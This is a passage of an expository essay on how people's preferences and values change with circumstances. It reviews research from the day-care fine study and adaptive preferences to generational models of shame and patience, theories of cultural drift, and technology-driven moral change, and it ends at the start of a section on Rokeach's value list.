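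Gneezy and Rustichini, however, attribute the continued lateness to a change in what parents believed. The parents' agreement with the centre did not specify what would happen if they were late, and some may have feared something serious, such as losing the place. They learned from the small fine that lateness was less serious than that. They still knew this after the fine ended, so they could go on arriving late while caring about the teachers as much as before. Four weeks without the fine is also a short time for a new habit to fade.

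The idea that the fine simply replaced guilt also doesn't easily explain why lateness didn't rise further when the fine was removed. Suppose a parent would pay £5 to avoid feeling guilty, and a £2 fine removes the guilt. Being late then costs the parent £2 instead of £5, so lateness rises. If the fine is then removed and the guilt doesn't return, being late costs nothing, and lateness should rise again. Perhaps it didn't because the fine was too small to matter, or because some of the guilt returned.

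In *Is a fine still a price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to replicate the day-care study by giving online participants written scenarios and asking how they would behave. They did not reproduce the main result. Participants expected to be late less often with a fine, and they found no sign that the fine changed participants' moral concerns about lateness. This casts some doubt on how general the effect is, but it is not a close replication, because people imagining a fine may not know how they would act after weeks of paying one. The online workers, similarly, wrongly predicted that a bonus would spoil their task.

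A new field experiment could separate the explanations if the centres told all parents at the start exactly what happens if they are late, including that no child will lose a place over it. If a fine still increased lateness, and the increase lasted for months after the fine ended, what parents learned from the fine could hardly be the reason. It would be more plausible that they had come to care less about the teacher's time.

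## Adjusting what one wants to what one can get

Losing the means to an end may also change what people want. In one of Aesop's fables, a hungry fox jumps for a bunch of grapes, fails to reach them and walks away saying that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form or lose because some options are out of reach. Many economists and utilitarians judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, a rule that kept the fox away from the grapes wouldn't make him worse off, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to cite his wants in defence of the rule.

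Taken literally, the fable describes a change in belief. The fox says the grapes are sour, which is false, and he may like sweet grapes as much as ever. For his wants to have changed, he would have to know that the grapes were ripe and no longer care for them. Either change would relieve his frustration, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Adaptation, planning and learning

People sometimes deliberately try to change what they want. A runner with a ruined knee may decide to stop wanting to run marathons and teach himself to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning, and Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended it. The fox's want, by contrast, fades because frustration is unpleasant, and he doesn't notice why. Elster thinks planners tend to look for more to enjoy in what they have, whereas unnoticed adaptation mostly makes what is out of reach seem worse. Unnoticed adaptation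 can also go too far, so that people stop wanting things they could get.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning differs from sour grapes in that it leaves a person's preferences coherent. A fox who turned down ripe grapes but still loved every other sweet fruit would have trouble explaining why. The runner would have no such trouble if he had also come to care less about speed and more about being in the water.

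People also change their preferences by learning from experience. Someone from a village may move to a city and find that it suits her better. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by looking at what happens when the options change back. If she has learned that she likes city life better, she will still prefer it after she has to return to the village. If her preferences are adapting to her options, she will prefer whichever place she is stuck in.

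Elster also gives a condition meant to rule out adaptation. If a person does what she wants and was free to do otherwise, her want can't be a product of having no alternative. The condition works for the fox but less well for someone whose options opened up only recently, since she may still have wants she formed when she had no choice.

Elster's test for learning resembles the restored-costs test. But on his account, a fox who wants grapes again as soon as somebody lowers the vine had stopped wanting them for a while, and the restored-costs test misses this kind of change. If the fox had wanted grapes all along, we would expect him to have kept minding that he had none.

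### Widows who did not complain

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people who have been poor or powerless for most of their lives. They may learn to hope for little and take pleasure in small mercies, and then seem satisfied in surveys. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off.

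Nearly all of this gap comes from the vaguer answer, "indifferent", which 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows gave. That leaves 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows who said they were ill, almost no difference. So the two groups disagreed mainly about what counts as being less than well. The widows may have expected less of their bodies, or may have thought it improper to complain to an official. Either way, the figures are good evidence for Sen's main point, that people's reports about their own condition can be misleading, but not that the widows cared less about health.

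In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a case that comes closer to the question of ends. Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and the women's earlier acceptance seems to be one of these.

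These women differ from the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. They had never expected to have piped water, so they may never have wanted it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's notion covers only cases in which a person rejects a want because it is painful to have it and be unable to satisfy it. Nussbaum also includes lifelong habituation. But her case doesn't require any change in ends. The women presumably always wanted their children to be healthy, and the programme told them they could ask the government to help with this. That would be a change in belief. The case for adaptive ends would be stronger if the women had known all along that clean water was possible elsewhere and had not minded going without it.

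### Reasonable compromises

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader objects that writers on adaptive preferences too readily describe deprived women as unable to think for themselves. For example, a woman may eat last and least in her household to keep the goodwill of her husband's family, because without it she would have nowhere to live. This is a reasonable choice given her options, and she may know that she would eat more if it were safe to. An outsider may wrongly infer that she doesn't value her own health.

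Khader is right about this woman, and the distinction between price response and value change explains why. Each extra helping puts her home at risk, so she has more reason than her husband to eat less, even if her health matters to her as much as his does to him. If she inherited a house of her own and then ate properly, we would conclude that her ends had not changed. Philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which such women are irrational or lack autonomy with theories on which accepting abuse can be a sound response to the alternatives.

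Nussbaum's view can be defended in two ways. First, a bargain can be reasonable without being a reason to leave the conditions as they are, which Khader accepts. Second, a person may come to believe in what she first did as a bargain. A woman who eats last at 20 to protect her home may believe at 50 that women ought to eat last, and teach her daughters-in-law the same. If she still eats last after she has inherited the house, one of her ends has probably changed, or at least a moral belief has.

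Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference but reserves it for preferences that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that we could expect to change under better conditions. This definition implies that the preference will not long outlast the conditions. It therefore excludes the woman who continues to eat last for the rest of her life, whatever anyone offers her, even though deprivation has changed her ends the most.

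Donald Bruckner objects that many adaptive preferences are rational. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that a preference's rationality depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection, not on whether it arose from limited options. This is plausible for everyday cases. Someone who can't afford to sail may come to love hill walking, and it would be strange to call that love defective because of how it arose. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) likewise disputes Elster's claim that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy and rationality.

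An obvious objection to Bruckner is that people's circumstances can shape their reflection too. A woman who grew up believing that good wives obey will probably endorse her wish to obey. Bruckner could require that people reflect with full information about the alternatives, but he thinks this would be too demanding, and he acknowledges that the notion of endorsement needs more work. His defence still separates whether an end changed from whether the change was bad. The hill walker's ends may well have adapted, but they don't need correcting.

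### Outcomes that look better as they become likelier

Psychologists have tried to produce the fox's reaction in experiments. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts, attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from an eight-point win for Al Gore (51% to 43%) to an eight-point win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

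Republicans rated each candidate as more desirable when the forecast favoured him (p < 0.001). Democrats did the same for Gore (p < 0.05), and less clearly for Bush (p = 0.07). Independents and undecided voters showed no trend. Kay and his colleagues think that people rationalise an outcome only if they care about it.

In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees was 20%, 50% or 80% likely. They rated a large cut as less attractive when it was less likely, and a large rise as less unattractive when it was more likely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference. (The forecasts were only partly convincing. When Kay and colleagues asked 183 other students how likely the changes seemed, on a 9-point scale, the averages were 4.3, 4.6 and 6.0.)

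Each participant gave one set of ratings, so the studies compare different people and don't track how any one person's ratings changed. A student who objects less to an 80% chance of higher fees surely doesn't care less about money. More likely, she has thought of something good about the rise, such as better laboratories. She may even have had a reason to, because the students read that the estimate came from the university's trustees and reflected its economic situation. A large, very likely rise might therefore have suggested that the university badly needed the money. Kay and colleagues show that a forecast can change how people rate an outcome, but people can rate an outcome differently while still judging it by the same ends.

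The psychologist Kristin Laurin studied what happens when an expected change actually arrives. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes in more detail:

- In San Francisco, people who answered a survey on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more favourable to it than people who answered on the Tuesday before.
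- In Ontario, smokers said how much of their smoking they did in various places, and answered again around the time when a law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who answered after the ban now reported that they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first said. Those who answered just before it did not change their estimates.
- Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. They were more favourable afterwards, even if they had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration.

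The Ontario smokers seem to have revised their memories rather than their love of smoking on patios. It is harder to say what changed in the other two studies, but a few days is very little time for someone to acquire a new end, and a bottle ban taking effect gives people no reason to care more about the sea. Laurin describes people as finding ways to feel better about something they are stuck with. The strength of the reaction also varies by issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court's ruling in Roe v. Wade, while the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage had less effect on attitudes. Other events over a year could also affect attitudes, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the surveys taken days apart.

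None of these studies reversed the change. If San Francisco had repealed its ban after a month and people had immediately returned to their old opinion of it, that would suggest they had only been making the best of things.

### Goals that people devalue after failing

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) did give people the option back in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, which reports six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants took a practice cognitive test and then received made-up feedback. In the version that Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes, half heard that they were in the bottom 20% and half that they were in the top 20%. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they scored in the top 10% on the real test.

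People who believed they had failed the test expected less happiness from a top score than the other group did. They also said that the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When the researchers then told everyone that they had achieved a top score, both groups were equally happy, and the people who had supposedly failed were much happier than they had predicted. The main exceptions were people strongly motivated to achieve, who still correctly expected success to feel good.

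This is the best evidence of the three on whether people still want something while denying that they do. If the group that failed had stopped caring about doing well, a top score should have pleased them less than it pleased the others. Sjåstad and his colleagues conclude that these people protected themselves by underestimating how much they would enjoy success. On that reading, they valued success as much as before, and only what they said and expected had changed.

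However, someone who expects to come near the bottom and comes near the top may be delighted by the surprise itself, which could hide a real drop in how much they care about the test. The whole sequence also takes place within one experiment, so these results don't show whether someone who fails an entrance exam at 18 and never retakes it would still care about it at 50.

In an interview in *Why do we give up so easily?* (Folkestad, 2017), Sjåstad says that devaluing a goal can be useful if it really is out of reach, because people can then put their effort into other goals. But if it only looks out of reach, they may not try again. When the means to an end improve, people who have talked themselves out of wanting it may not notice that it has become possible, and their behaviour will then look like that of people who never wanted it.

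### Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice design

Psychologists had a much older source of evidence that people devalue what they can't have. Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of objects, such as art prints, choose which of two they would like to have, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The object they chose usually moves up in the second rating or ranking, and the one they turned down usually moves down. For over fifty years, most psychologists explained this "spreading" by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. On this account, a person who has given up a print feels better if she thinks less of it.

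Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. People rush, or hardly look at some of the prints, so their first ranking is only a rough guide to what they like. Their choice gives more information about what they liked all along, and the researcher uses that same choice to decide which changes in ranking count as positive spreading.

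In a made-up example, a hundred people all rank print A 7th and print B 9th. In truth, 75 of them prefer A and would put it 4 places ahead of B if they ranked carefully. The other 25 prefer B by the same amount. Everyone chooses the print they prefer and then ranks the prints again, this time carefully.

| Group | People | A's lead in first ranking | A's lead in second ranking | Movement in favour of the chosen print |
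|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 75 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chose B | 25 | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Average of all | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On average, A's lead over B is the same in both rankings, and nobody has changed their mind. But the chosen print has gained 3 places on the rejected one, because the calculation counts movement towards the print a person chose as positive, whether that was A or B.

A control group that ranks the prints twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Since researchers don't know what the control group would have chosen, they usually compare it only with participants who chose the print they had ranked higher. In the example, they would drop the 25 people who chose B. The remaining 75 show a gain of 2 places and the control group shows none, so choosing seems to have made the difference. Chen and Risen report that about 25% of participants typically choose the lower-ranked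 item.

They then tested this by having people rank all the items twice before choosing. The item people later chose had already risen between the two rankings, before the choice could have affected it.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later argued that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically incorrect as stated, though they recover part of the result. Their criticism doesn't affect examples like the one above, and a researcher who sees spreading in the old design still can't tell whether preferences changed.

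Other researchers redesigned the experiment to avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. So choosing seems to change how people evaluate things, though perhaps not in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, found no effect of merely having chosen.

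Even if choosing something makes people like it more, it may not change what they value for its own sake. A woman who chooses one print over another may come to like its colours more while caring about art as much as before. She also chose to give up the other print, whereas the fox had no say in how high the grapes hung, and most of the people Sen and Nussbaum wrote about had no say in which options were closed to them.

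## How values change between generations as conditions change

If a woman eats last for so many years that she comes to believe women ought to, one of her intrinsic values has changed. But a society's values can change even if no adult's do. If parents raise their children for the conditions they expect them to face, each generation can keep its intrinsic values for life while the next grows up with different ones.

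### Shame and the risk of pregnancy

In 1900, about 6% of American women had had sex before marriage by age 19. A century later, about 75% had. Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, explain this with a model in which parents decide how much shame to instil in their daughters. Parents care about their daughters' standard of living, and a young woman who has a child outside marriage could lose her chance of an education, a job or a good match. Shame makes daughters more cautious, but instilling it takes effort. As contraception improves, parents have less reason to make that effort.

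The following illustration is much simpler than their model. Let s, between 0 and 1, be the amount of shame that parents instil, and suppose their daughter has premarital sex with probability 1 − s. If she does, she becomes pregnant with probability q, which her parents count as a loss of L. Instilling shame costs them ks²/2, where k reflects how hard it is. Parents choose s to minimise

ks²/2 + qL(1 − s)

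The derivative with respect to s is ks − qL, which is zero when s = qL/k. If L = 10 and k = 5, a fall in q from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts shame from 0.8 to 0.2.

| Risk of pregnancy (q) | Shame (s) | Daughters who have premarital sex | Daughters who become pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 8% |

Pregnancies rise at first even as contraception improves, because more daughters take the risk. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues note the same paradox in the United States, where births outside marriage became more common as contraception got better.

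L and k stay the same in every row, so the parents' goals have not changed. The parents are responding to a lower risk, much as they would to a lower price. But their daughters grow up with different values. If contraception suddenly disappeared, a woman raised with s = 0.2 would be more careful, but she would not acquire the shame her grandmother felt, though she would instil it in her own daughters.

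Shame is not quite the same as valuing chastity for its own sake. A woman can feel ashamed of something she doesn't consider wrong and want to be rid of the feeling, just as she might want to be rid of a phobia. Parents probably pass on a mixture of shame and moral belief.

In the full model, a girl weighs the pleasure of sex against the harm a birth would do her, multiplied by the chance of a birth. The harm is her lost prospects and her shame, minus an allowance for how many of her peers are having sex. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used estimates that contraception had a yearly failure rate of 72% in 1900 and 28% in 2002. From these, they put a sexually active girl's risk of pregnancy over her teenage years at 45% at the start of the century and 20% at the end. They chose most of the other numbers to fit the United States around 2000, then ran the model from 1900 onwards.

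In the model, premarital sex rises from 26% to 64%. It also rose in reality, but from a much lower starting point of 6%. Adding a church or state that puts pressure on parents lowers the model's starting point to 17%. This addition has some historical basis, since parishes had to pay for abandoned children, and premarital sex accounted for 69% of criminal cases in New Haven between 1710 and 1750.

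The model can also roughly separate the effect of changed values from the effect of changed risks. If parents had gone on instilling as much shame as they did in 1900, 53% of girls would still have had premarital sex by the end of the period. By this measure, safer sex alone accounts for 27 of the 38 percentage points of increase, and a more relaxed upbringing for the other 11. If parents in 1900 had already behaved like parents today, 43% of girls would have had premarital sex then, so upbringing would account for 17 points and safer sex for 21. Either way, more than half of the increase in the model is a response to safer sex.

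The timing is more surprising, because parents' efforts stay flat until the 1980s and then fall steeply, although contraception improves fairly steadily. Safer sex gives parents less to fear, but it also leaves more girls close to undecided, so a little extra shame changes more decisions. These two effects cancel out for decades. The formula s = qL/k includes only the first, which is why shame falls steadily in the table. People living through the 1980s would have seen the drop as a sudden change in attitude with no material cause.

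Attitudes to premarital sex lagged behind behaviour. In 1968, only 15% of American women told pollsters that premarital sex was not wrong or was wrong only sometimes, though about 40% of 19-year-olds had had it. By 1983, 45% of women said so. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assume that each generation approves of premarital sex to the extent that it practised it, so they attribute the lag entirely to older generations. But a rise of 30 points in 15 years is hard to explain only by younger generations replacing older ones, so some adults probably changed their minds too.

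A thought experiment in the same paper separates the effect of upbringing from that of current circumstances. A girl grows up where contraception is poor and moves at about 15 to a country where it is good. In the model, she is more likely to have premarital sex than girls who stayed, but less likely than girls born in the new country, who face the same risk of pregnancy. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence for them, but researchers could look for the same pattern among real migrants.

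The direct evidence that shame matters comes from a survey of American teenagers. Among girls who had not yet had sex in the first wave, those who felt one standard deviation less shame were about 5 percentage points more likely to have started by the second wave, in 1996. This is suggestive, though a girl with little interest in sex may find it easier to disapprove of sex.

The theory does not easily explain why people abandoned rules about premarital sex so quickly while religious rules about food survived. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, who raise this question, suggest that sexual desire gives people an unusually strong motive to drop a rule. If so, a value that is no longer useful may disappear only if people find it a burden.

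### Patience and the taste for leisure

Parents can also prepare their children for an occupation. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) use this idea in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* to explain why artisans and merchants overtook the British aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. An apprentice worked for years for little reward before earning well, while a landowner's income was fairly steady throughout life. An artisan's child therefore needed more patience than a landowner's child.

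Suppose a steady career is worth 50 units of satisfaction in youth and 50 later, while a craft is worth 20 in youth and 100 later. If a child gives later life a weight of β, the steady career is worth 50 + 50β and the craft 20 + 100β, so the child will choose the craft if β is above 0.6. Raising β by 0.1 adds 5 units to the value of the steady career and 10 to that of the craft, so parents who expect their child to learn a craft have twice as much reason to teach patience as parents who expect a steady career. A patient child is also more likely to choose a craft and will then have the same reason to teach patience to the next generation, so families that started out alike can gradually diverge.

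Doepke and Zilibotti treat the love of leisure in the same way. Parents who expect their children to live by their own labour teach them to tolerate hard work, while parents who expect them to live on rents teach them music or fox hunting. When factories began to reward saving and effort, the middle class already had the right habits. But success undermined those habits, because an industrialist's grandchildren could live on the family's capital and had more reason to develop a taste for leisure. They call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family, and cite a study of 1,149 British business leaders in which third-generation owners accumulated wealth more slowly than founders.

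They also report that the urban middle classes bought most government bonds, while much of the aristocracy lived on borrowed money. In 1847 one observer claimed that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. This doesn't prove that aristocrats were impatient, because a man with secure rents for life has less reason to save than an equally patient artisan. Legal restrictions also often prevented landowners from selling land, so mortgaging it was the only way to raise money.

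The younger sons of landowners are better evidence. They inherited no estate and had to find an occupation, but few went into business. Among Cambridge graduates, about 60% entered the Church between 1752 and 1849, and almost none chose business. Since younger sons did not have their fathers' rents, their upbringing is a plausible explanation. But it could have taught them snobbery about trade as much as impatience, and family connections could make a career in the Church easier to start.

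Doepke and Zilibotti consider two rival explanations, that land lost its value and that landowners lacked industrial skills. The first doesn't explain why aristocratic wealth grew more slowly than that of the new industrialists even while rents were rising. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878 before falling by about a quarter. As for the second, many of the people who succeeded also lacked industrial skills, since 22% of industrialists had fathers who were farmers or yeomen.

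Karl Marx thought culture reflected the material interests of whoever controlled production, while Max Weber emphasised the influence of religion on the rise of capitalism. Doepke and Zilibotti's theory combines these two traditions. They think economic conditions shaped the values of each class, and these values then helped determine which class prospered.

### Growing up with security

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart first proposed in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that whole populations change their priorities as they become more secure. *Changing Values among Western Publics 1970–2006* describes the two hypotheses in his theory. According to the scarcity hypothesis, people prioritise whatever is in short supply, so those who feel safe and well fed pay more attention to belonging, esteem and intellectual satisfaction. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people's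 basic values largely reflect the conditions of their youth, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

Inglehart compares the scarcity hypothesis to diminishing marginal utility. Like Hanson's example of water, the hypothesis does not by itself imply any change in what people value for its own sake. The claim about values comes from the socialisation hypothesis. If people who grew up poor still put security first after decades of prosperity, scarcity has affected more than the marginal utility of goods.

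The first data came from 1970 surveys of six Western European countries, in which Inglehart classified people as materialists if they prioritized economic and physical security, and as post-materialists if they prioritized autonomy and self-expression. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those born after the Second World War.

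One survey cannot show whether these young people would become materialists as they aged. Inglehart later added comparisons between rich and poor countries and trends over 35 years, and concluded that the predicted change between generations had taken place. He also argues in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) that security depends on welfare institutions as well as income. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since people in a rich country who are still materialist may simply have felt insecure.

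The main doubt is whether conditions in childhood shape later values. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, used European Community surveys to check whether the economy of people's youth predicted their answers later in life. They found no significant effect. The economy at the time of the interview did matter, and education explained why younger people scored higher on postmaterialism.

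If Duch and Taylor are right, part of what looked like a change in values was a response to current conditions. People may name inflation as a priority when prices are rising without any change in what they ultimately value. The effect of education is harder to interpret, because schools could change what students value, what they believe about politics, or which answers they think respectable. On their account, education could still carry values from one generation to the next, but prosperity in childhood would matter mainly because it pays for more schooling. *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* (Tormos 2012) examines how far post-materialism changes within a generation during adulthood.

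### Freedoms that become useful

In the political scientist Christian Welzel's theory, freedom is of little use to people who lack the money, education or contacts to do much with it. As technology gives ordinary people more of these "action resources", freedoms become useful, people come to value them, and governments come under pressure to guarantee them. *Freedom Rising* (Welzel 2014) distinguishes the utility of freedoms, the value people place on them and the right to them. *Evolution, Empowerment and Emancipation* calls the process climbing the "utility ladder of freedoms".

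Welzel measures what he calls emancipative values with twelve World Values Survey questions, which Bates (2014) describes as covering autonomy, choice, equality and voice. They include whether to protect free speech and whether people should have more say at work. Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) apply the theory to reproductive freedoms, where traditional norms about family and sex had lasted longer. They compare countries, generations and trends over time.

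Such comparisons can show that support for freedom rises with the means to use it, but it is less clear that people value freedom differently. If a shopkeeper supports free speech because she now needs newspapers to expose corrupt officials, free speech has gained instrumental value for her, but its intrinsic value to her may not have changed. Bates also says that the theory appeals to desires deeply rooted in human nature. If people always wanted to run their own lives and now have the means to, the ladder describes a very large change in how far they act on that desire, while the desire itself stays the same.

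Welzel's theory can explain a change in ends only if people come to value for its own sake what they first valued as useful. This could happen through the fusion of means and ends, or through parents teaching their children to stand up for themselves because doing so has become useful. One could test this by checking whether people keep defending a freedom after it stops being useful to them. Causation may also run the other way, since a population free to study, trade and organise will probably acquire more resources.

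### Energy and the truth of values

The historian Ian Morris extends the argument over thousands of years in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy broadly determines which values succeed in it. Foragers tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept steep hierarchies of wealth, rank and sex, but tolerate less violence. People in fossil-fuel societies reject most political and sexual hierarchy, accept some inequality of wealth, and tolerate very little violence.

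In Morris's account, competition between societies spreads the values that fit their conditions, even if nobody holds those values because they are useful. Large-scale farming needs people to organise labour and defend land, so farming societies that accepted kings and lords could grow and absorb those that did not. In the economists' models, by contrast, parents deliberately adjust what they teach.

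The anthropological and historical accounts Morris relies on do fit a broad pattern, but energy use is hard to separate from population, settled life and the growth of states, all of which changed at roughly the same times. Some fishing peoples on the north-west coast of North America are exceptions, since they had hereditary nobles and slaves though they did not farm. Morris can reply that rich salmon runs let them settle and store food, but then storage seems to matter as much as the type of energy. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes his work as quite abstract and concerned with large-scale effects, which is fair, since it offers little help in predicting what a particular family will teach its children.

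In a reply published with Morris's book, Korsgaard objects that people hold their values because they believe them to be true, not because they find them useful. A peasant who obeyed his lord because he thought obedience was right would keep obeying when nobody was watching. If he thought only that farming societies work better when peasants obey, he would have much less reason to obey when he could get away with not obeying. So a value can be useful in the way Morris describes only if people don't hold it because it is useful.

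Korsgaard shows that Morris's explanation of how values spread cannot replace the reasons people themselves have for holding them. His explanation also leaves out the possibility that people sometimes change their values because they find good arguments, and that societies benefit afterwards. But her argument doesn't refute his account, because people can spread a useful value while sincerely believing it to be true.

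Her point also raises a problem for the theory of parental shame. Most parents in 1900 presumably taught their daughters that premarital sex was wrong, not that it was too risky with the contraception available. If they believed it was wrong, better contraception gave them no direct reason to stop teaching this. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues could say that moral conviction weakens when breaking a rule seems to have no bad consequences. That is plausible, but it means that the parents' own beliefs change, as well as how they raise their daughters.

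### Hanson on cultural drift

In all these theories, values follow conditions, with some delay. Robin Hanson doubts that they still do, at least in a way that helps societies survive. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he describes three ways a culture can change. It can follow a programme that evolved long ago, for example if humans have an inherited tendency to behave differently when they are rich. It can change by selection, as cultures that work badly lose out to better ones. He calls any other change drift, which nobody has particular reason to think is adaptive.

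Hanson argues that selection among cultures used to limit drift in their values. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, living close to subsistence and exposed to plague and invasion. Those that adopted harmful values tended to disappear. Today there are only a few large cultures, which are rich and rarely destroy each other in war, so their serious mistakes can last a long time. People also change their values about family, work and death more readily than they would replace a telephone system.

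Hanson supports this with an analogy to companies. A company's culture tends to deteriorate over time, and most attempts to repair it fail, even though managers can fire people and stand to make a lot of money. Industry still improves because good companies replace bad ones. Large cultures have weaker leadership and are rarely replaced, so he expects their accumulated changes to be harmful on balance. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not show which changes are harmful, and he accepts that little can be said about any single one.

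Hanson's view is partly compatible with the other theories, because values can fit individuals' circumstances without being useful to their society. Parents who relax about premarital sex may be doing what is best for their daughters, but a society in which everybody does what is best for their own children may have too few children to sustain itself. Hanson disagrees more with Morris, who relies on the selection between societies that Hanson thinks has almost stopped.

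Inglehart and Welzel report that values in rich countries change in the same direction, which one would not expect if values were merely drifting. But this is weaker evidence against Hanson than it looks, because rich countries may be copying one another. They watch the same films and send their elites to the same universities, and twenty countries that copy each other are closer to one case than to twenty. Hanson could also attribute the shared direction to an old programme for reacting to wealth, which may no longer suit people who are far richer than any of their ancestors. A long loss of security would help test whether values follow conditions. If parents went back to teaching thrift and obedience, values would seem to be following conditions. Drift would be more plausible if parents kept the values of the prosperous years long after these had become harmful.

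### Six routes from technology to morality

Hanson says he would worry much less if the world changed only by offering people more options at lower prices. But Danaher and Sætra list new options and lower prices as the first two of six mechanisms by which technology changes morality. Two of the six affect decisions, three affect relationships and one affects perception.

| What technology changes | Example | What can follow |
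|---|---|---|
| The available options | Ventilators keep a body working after the brain has stopped | New rules about death and organ donation |
| The costs of a choice | Contraception lowers the risk of pregnancy | Acceptance of premarital sex |
| Who can form relationships | Telephones and the internet connect distant people | Moral concern for people further away |
| What people expect of each other | Email makes it possible to reply at any hour | A duty to reply, and then a right to switch off |
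| The balance of power | Car buyers can compare prices online | More honest salespeople |
| What people perceive | Ultrasound shows the foetus | A view of the foetus as a separate patient |

Danaher and Sætra's "moral change" includes changes in what people believe to be good or right and in how they act on it, so it covers more than changes in ends. The car salespeople may have become more honest only because customers could now catch them lying or walk away. The new information in an ultrasound image can lead people to treat a foetus differently without changing what they care about. Each of the six mechanisms changes the situation people respond to, but changing an intrinsic value also requires a further process, such as upbringing or long use of a means, to turn the response into an end.

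The taxonomy also does not predict the direction of change. Danaher and Sætra give the example of truth, which they think digital media have made harder to find. People might give up on it and look online for reassurance or a sense of belonging instead, or they might value truth more because it has become rare. Both reactions are easy to imagine, as they are for many other values that become harder to realize.

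*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the effects of a technology depend on the concepts people use to understand it. Ventilators could keep patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped, but the moral implications became clear only as people developed the concept of brain death. A society with a different concept might have drawn different conclusions about the same machine.

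A change in one norm can also lead to a change in another. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade's argument that contraception first made premarital sex acceptable, and that some of the people who then had sex used no contraception or had it fail. As births outside marriage became more common, they also lost much of their stigma. Contraception had made sex safer but had not made it easier to raise a child alone. If Adshade is right, a norm can weaken because a related norm has weakened, even if the hardship it protected people from is as great as ever.

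## How stable a person's values are

Most theories of how values change between generations assume that adults largely keep the values they grew up with. Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis and the models in which parents instil shame or patience both depend on this. Psychologists and sociologists have tested the assumption with panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions months or years apart.

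### Ratings of importance

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up a widely used list of values in two parts. Its terminal values are states of affairs, such as a world at peace or a comfortable life, and its instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being helpful or obedient. But the labels don't determine what a particular person values for its own sake. One person may want a comfortable life only so that they can work harder, and another may value being helpful as an end.

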